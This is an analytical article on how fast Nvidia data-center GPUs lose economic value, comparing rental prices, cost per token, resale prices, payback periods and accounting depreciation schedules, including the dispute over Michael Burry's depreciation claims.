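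By that rule, owners should have been replacing H100s in 2025, when even the cheap ones rented for about $2, but the chips stayed in full use. One reason is that Blackwells were scarce too, and an owner who can get only a few will put them in an empty building before replacing machines that make money. Another is that token prices change. They fell by almost 60% between May and November 2026, according to Kress, and would presumably fall further if every owner switched to chips that produce 4.6 times as many tokens.

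Old buildings can also make it hard to replace old chips with new ones. Huang's 100-megawatt Hopper example used 1,400 racks, or about 70 kilowatts each including overheads. Lockwood notes that Nvidia designed the B300 systems for full liquid cooling, and that a Rubin Ultra rack will need 600 kilowatts. Many sites couldn't take such a rack without major work, so removing old chips may not free up power that new ones can use.

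Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* says that power constraints and older facilities keep old GPUs profitable, and reports that CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts into 2029. A power shortage gives the owner of a modern site a reason to replace old chips, but it also delays new sites, which keeps new chips off the market and supports rental prices for old ones.

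### What Ornn's data show

Ornn wrote its September study to challenge the idea that each Nvidia generation makes the last one obsolete. It took each chip's spot rent on 1 September and divided it by published figures for token output. One test model, Llama-2-70B, is dense, which means that it uses all of its parameters for every token. The other, gpt-oss-120b, is sparse and uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters at a time. "Full use" assumes a chip that is always busy with no capacity in reserve, and the base case uses lower output figures, where possible from tests that mimic live requests. Costs are in dollars per million output tokens:

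| Test | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, full use | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Dense, base case | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, full use | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sparse, base case | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

The B200 is easily the cheapest chip for the dense model, but the A100 is the cheapest for the sparse one, six years after its launch. Ornn argues that a lot of current work, such as long-running agents and large batches of tests, doesn't need fast answers and will run on whichever chip is cheapest.

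These costs include rent, so a chip that few people want can look cheap per token because its rent is low. If A100 rents rose by 25%, the chip would lose its cost advantage over the B200 at full use on the sparse model. The H200 is a faster version of the H100, yet it is the most expensive chip in every row because customers were paying so much to rent it, which benefited its owners. The table helps customers find the lowest cost per token, but it is a poor guide to how long a chip will earn money for its owner.

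Ornn acknowledges that the sparse A100 result also depends on measurements from different setups. A reasonable guess for the A100's rental price is $1.20, based on the $1 price in December 2025 and a later 20% rise. At that price, Ornn's costs imply that an H100 is 2.9 times as fast as an A100 on the dense model but only 1.2 times as fast on the sparse one. Some of that difference may be real, but it is so large that the H100 was probably running less well-tuned software in the sparse test. The dense A100 figure is also an estimate.

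Ornn's occupancy data are better evidence, because they don't depend on any speed test. Between 1 March and 1 September 2026, the share of listed A100 capacity that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%. Over the same months, listed capacity grew by 13% and the spot price by 20%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100 capacity at higher prices, so demand must have grown. However, the data cover only on-demand providers that Ornn tracks, and some of the extra capacity may have come from chips whose long contracts had ended.

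Ornn also says the study doesn't establish why demand grew. Open-weight models may have given the A100 a lasting role. But Blackwell rents more than doubled in the same months, and customers who couldn't get newer chips may have rented A100s instead. If that was the main cause, demand for A100s will weaken as the shortage eases.

The study's longest view comes from its term prices, the hourly rates for rentals of different lengths. A five-year A100 rental costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month rental, compared with 60% for the H100, 44% for the H200 and 54% for both the B200 and B300. From these, Ornn works out the rate implied for the fourth and fifth years alone:

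| Chip | Rate in years 4–5, as a share of the one-month rate | Implied average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 47% | 17% |
| H200 | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 31% | 25% |
| B300 | 43% | 19% |

The A100's slow decline is less impressive because its rent has already fallen a long way, whereas the one-month rates for newer chips include a large scarcity premium. The B200's one-year price is 98% of its one-month price, and most of the drop comes later, which suggests Ornn's analysts expected the shortage to last about another year.

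For the H100, a one-month rate of about $3 an hour would imply roughly $1.40 an hour between late 2029 and 2031, which is still more than three times the cash cost and far from Huang's prediction. But these prices are analysts' estimates, and no one has offered to trade at them. Ornn published the H100 estimates in August 2026, during a shortage and before Rubin had reached customers in volume.

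## What are older chips worth, and do they pay back their cost?

In March 2026 a used V100 sold for about $60, a used A100 for $1,900 to $5,800 and a used H100 for about $18,500. Owners who bought H100s in late 2023 had probably earned back the full cost by the end of 2025. At the low rents of October 2025, the same purchase would have taken three and a half to five years to pay off, not much less than the five or six years over which most large owners spread the cost in their accounts.

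### Second-hand prices

The resale prices come from Cao and colleagues, who built the cluster of used V100s. They are for the GPU alone, without a server:

| Chip | Launch price | Used price, March 2026 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 (May 2018) | $60 | 48% |
| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 (May 2020) | $1,900 | 27% |
| A100, 80 GB | – | $5,800 | – |
| H100 | – | $18,500 | – |

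A used H100 sells for 42% less than the reported 2024 price of a new one, which was roughly $32,000. The A100 version with twice the memory sells for three times as much as the other version, presumably because large models need the extra memory.

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the V100 and 40 GB A100 prices:

```
price at age t = launch price × exp(−(t/τ)^β)
```

Here τ sets how long the decline takes, and β sets its shape. The price falls by the same percentage every month if β is 1, and by a growing percentage as the chip ages if β is above 1. The fit gives τ = 48.3 months and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 months and β = 4.66 for the A100, so both chips lose value slowly at first and then very fast.

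The early part of that curve is guesswork, because data centers still use the chips during the first three years and there were no bulk resale prices to collect. The formula implies, strangely, that an A100 kept 92% of its price at age three while a V100 kept 61%. Extending it forward also gives a strange result, with the 40 GB A100 falling from $1,900 in March 2026 to about $180 by May 2027. The almost perfect fit to the data means little, because a flexible curve can closely fit so few points. Cao and colleagues themselves bought V100s for $215 each in May 2024, when the curve gives about $715, though part of that gap may be a bulk discount.

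The fall from $215 to $60 in 22 months is more informative because both are bulk prices. It is a decline of about 50% a year for a chip that was already six years old.

Wear doesn't explain the low price. Only one of the cluster's 128 GPUs failed in a year. The V100's problem is its electricity bill on large models. In a test with long prompts and a model of 70 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues put the V100's electricity at $0.20 per million tokens at US prices. An H100 cost $0.05 for electricity *and* the used GPU, spread over five years. Even a free V100 would therefore be four times as expensive. On a model of 8 billion parameters, the V100 was cheaper than the H100, so it still has some profitable work. (The electricity figures imply only about 70 watts per V100, far below its 300-watt rating, so its real disadvantage on large models may be bigger.)

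The 80 GB A100 also came out at $0.05 on the large model, which suggests the used prices of the A100 and H100 roughly reflected how much work each chip could do.

Sellers ask very different prices for the same card. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) cites a Reddit user's range of $2,000 to $4,000 for a used 40 GB A100 and a price of about $7,800 for a refurbished one from a specialized dealer. Condition and warranty explain some of the gap, but these are asking prices, and nobody knows how many cards sell at them. H100 resale prices are probably just as unclear.

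### Why is a used A100 so cheap?

The A100's rent has fallen more slowly than its resale price. Amazon first rented out the chip for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli puts the decline at 18% a year, but the $4.10 was a hyperscaler's list price, so the market rate may have fallen more slowly.

Resale prices should fall faster than rents because an older chip has fewer profitable years left, and its cash cost stays the same while its rent falls. With a cash cost of $0.40 an hour, the A100's hourly margin fell from $3.70 to about $0.90, a decline of 21% a year.

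Even so, $5,800 looks cheap for the 80 GB card. If customers rent it for 70% of hours, or 6,132 hours a year, and the owner pays the cash cost only for those hours, the card earns $3,800 to $7,200 a year and repays its price in 10 to 18 months. With returns that high, buyers should have bid up the card's price.

One reason they didn't is that a GPU can't be rented out on its own. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) attributes 44% of the hardware and energy costs of training large models to the chips, 29% to the rest of the servers and 17% to the network between them. At those proportions, a $5,800 card needs about $6,100 of other equipment, which raises the total to $11,900 and the payback time to between 20 and 37 months. This is probably the high end, since a buyer can get used servers too. The other parts of the V100 cluster cost only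 about $110 per GPU.

The difficulty of finding customers is harder to estimate. Ornn's 90% occupancy figure for the A100 covers established providers, and a newcomer with a few old servers might rent them out only half the time. If the newcomer charged $1.30 an hour and paid the cash cost around the clock, it would earn about $2,200 a year per card and need more than five years to recover $11,900. That could easily put off small investors, but it doesn't explain why cloud providers with plenty of customers didn't buy the cards, unless they were short of power and wanted to save it for newer chips.

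Expected price falls explain more. If rent starts at R and falls by a fraction d each year until it reaches the cash cost c, the owner's total earnings are

```
total = hours per year × [R − c − c × ln(R/c)] / −ln(1 − d)
```

With R = $1.30, the total equals the $11,900 installed cost if rents fall by 20% a year, which is very close to the A100's actual rate of decline. But the used price dates from March, when the rent was nearer $1. At that rent, a buyer breaks even only if rents fall by no more than 11% a year. A buyer who thought rents would fall by 30% a year would have expected to earn about $4,000 in total, less than the price of the bare card.

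Many buyers probably did expect something like that. SemiAnalysis recalls that, until late 2025, most observers assumed rents would keep falling steeply. The cost of a server and the expected fall in rents therefore explain most of the puzzle. A quick payback is normal for an old chip, because its owner can't count on many later years of income.

### How quickly does an H100 pay back?

After cash costs, Zeoli's $40,000 H100 from the second half of 2023 earned $32,500 in its first year at the spot prices of the time and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. If it rented for $2.35 an hour in years four through six, it would earn roughly $101,000 over all six years.

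Those early rents are generous, since they match SemiAnalysis's composite and one-year contracts were much cheaper. Contracts have an advantage for the owner, however, because the customer normally pays for every hour, used or not. Repeating the calculation with different rents and paid hours gives these payback times in years:

| Rent | Paid for 70% of hours | Paid for all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Composite prices from late 2023 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
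| One-year contracts from late 2023, renewed yearly | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| $1.70 throughout (October 2025 contract price) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| $2.35 throughout (March 2026 contract price) | 3.3 | 2.3 |

For the 2023 buyer, two years is probably the fairest estimate of the payback time. At a rental price of $1.70 an hour, the chip earns about $8,000 a year if customers pay for 70% of hours, and takes five years to pay back its cost. But $1.70 was a contract price, so three and a half years is more realistic for an owner with a steady customer.

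None of these figures includes interest, staff, repairs or taxes. Interest matters most when the payback is slow. At 10% a year, a five-year payback becomes more than seven years, while a 17-month payback gets only a few months longer. The calculation also leaves out the chip's resale value and uses a purchase price of $40,000 for every buyer, although H100s were probably cheaper by late 2025.

The same calculation gives very different results for newer hardware depending on the rent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimated that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs about $4.5 million installed and $0.2 million a year to operate. They found that large cloud providers charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, and concluded that a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year.

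Their rents amount to $10 to $16 per GPU-hour. In early March 2026 the B200 rented for $2.31 on Ornn's index, a price at which the rack would have needed about three and a half years to pay back its cost. At late November's $9.52, it would need nine months. This comparison is rough because the B200 is similar to, but not the same as, the chip in those racks. A one-year payback is realistic during a severe shortage, but an owner would be unwise to finance a data center assuming the shortage will last.

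### Book lives and the Burry dispute

Company accounts don't list GPUs separately. They give a useful life for servers and network equipment, and Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collects the figures from the latest annual reports:

| Company | Book life of servers | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Some cut from six to five in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 in 2025 |
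| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in the latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in the latest report |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |

Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute its shorter estimate of server life to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change reduced Amazon's net income by $1.0 billion in 2025. On the same day that Amazon shortened an estimate, Meta lengthened its own, which added $2.59 billion to Meta's net income. The two companies may use their servers differently, but it is hard to see why faster progress in AI would shorten the life of only one company's servers.

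Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, thinks all of these lives are too long. He estimates that the chips last two to three years and that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Jarc, a critic quoted by Fortune (2025), estimates an economic life of one or two years and argues that AI companies are keeping demand up by using investors' money to sell computing below cost. Brightman, in an article summarized by Fortune (2026), also considers five or six years far too long.

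Nvidia replied to Burry in a seven-page memo, telling analysts that A100s from 2020 were still running at high utilization. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since argued that better software can keep old hardware productive. According to Webull, Burry's answer is that a chip's continued use does not by itself justify depreciating it over a longer period.

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) separates whether a company spreads a chip's cost over the right period from whether the chip earns an adequate return, and notes that an old chip in working order doesn't settle either question. But the A100 and H100 still earn money as well as work. After more than three years on the market, an H100 rents for far more than its cash cost, so the estimate that its economic life would be two to three years has turned out to be too short.

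Resale prices give weaker support to the companies. After three years, a $32,000 H100 has a book value of $16,000 on a six-year schedule and zero on a three-year schedule. Used H100s sold for $18,500 in March 2026, when the oldest were three years old. That price was above the six-year book value of the oldest cards but below that of a card from early 2024, which was about $21,000. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin, and selling the GPU recovers little of what the owner spent on the server and installation.

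Burry's worry was also more reasonable in late 2025 than it looks now. As Rajgopal explains, US rules require a company to write equipment down if the cash it expects from it, without discounting, is less than the book value. After two years, Zeoli's $40,000 H100 had a book value of $26,700. Four more years at $1.70 an hour would have brought in $31,900, enough to avoid a write-down. If the owner had expected rents to fall 20% a year, the total would have been only about $21,000. (Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so a weak chip may not trigger a write-down on its own.)

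Those estimates held up only because rents rose. MBI Deep Dives argues in *The Shape of Compute Curve* that rents for old GPUs would be much lower if AI coding agents hadn't taken off in 2026, and doubts that sellers of computing know whether another such use will come along. Duprey, who thinks the new rental data weaken Burry's argument, also accepts that Rubin could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older chips.

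Zeoli objects instead to the timing of straight-line depreciation. Spreading the cost of a $40,000 H100 over six years gives a charge of $6,667 a year, which is 21% of the cash the chip earns in its first year and 56% in its sixth. A company that keeps adding new chips therefore looks more profitable than one with a fleet of mixed ages. In Zeoli's model, depreciation takes 31% of the fleet's cash earnings if the fleet grows by 50% a year and 40% if it stops growing. The objection is a good one for chips from 2023, which earned the most in their first year, but weaker for chips bought just before the 2026 rise. Lenders seem more cautious than accountants either way, since Zeoli reports that GPU-backed loans typically run for three to five years.

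The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, defends the longer lives by claiming that rents have stayed above a six-year straight line. This is true for the A100. A line from $4.10 in 2020 would have reached zero by 2026, when the chip still rented for more than $1. For the H100, it depends on the starting price. A line from the original $4.70 in March 2023 reaches about $1.80 in late November 2026, well below the actual rent of $2.95, but a line from the $8 shortage price reaches about $3.50, which is above it.

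Straight-line depreciation overstates a chip's value even when rent also falls in a straight line. If rent falls evenly to zero over six years, the owner has collected three-quarters of the total rent after three years. The chip's remaining value is then about a quarter of the original, before subtracting cash costs, but its book value is still half. The book value is right only if rents stay well above that straight-line decline.

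### Rates in economic models

Economists who model AI also need a depreciation rate, and two studies from the research group Epoch AI chose similar rates for unrelated reasons. Cottier and colleagues assume that training hardware loses about 28% of its value each year (0.14 orders of magnitude). They based this on how fast GPU computing power per dollar grows, and ignored hardware failures because the effect seemed small in comparison. They measured computing power in 32-bit arithmetic, and note that the rate would be higher if they counted gains from the lower-precision formats that AI chips now rely on.

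Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes chips depreciate by 30% a year. That figure comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, so it doesn't measure obsolescence. It is also far too high as a failure rate for modern chips, since Titan had hardware problems and replacement rates on Delta were much lower.

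A rate of 30% a year happens to be a reasonable estimate of how fast chips lose market value. The 40 GB A100's resale price fell by 27% a year, and the H100's short-notice rental price fell by about 26% a year between the shortages of 2023 and 2026. The 28% rate is better justified, but it is based on what new chips offer for the money, and old chips can hold their value longer when buyers can't get new ones.
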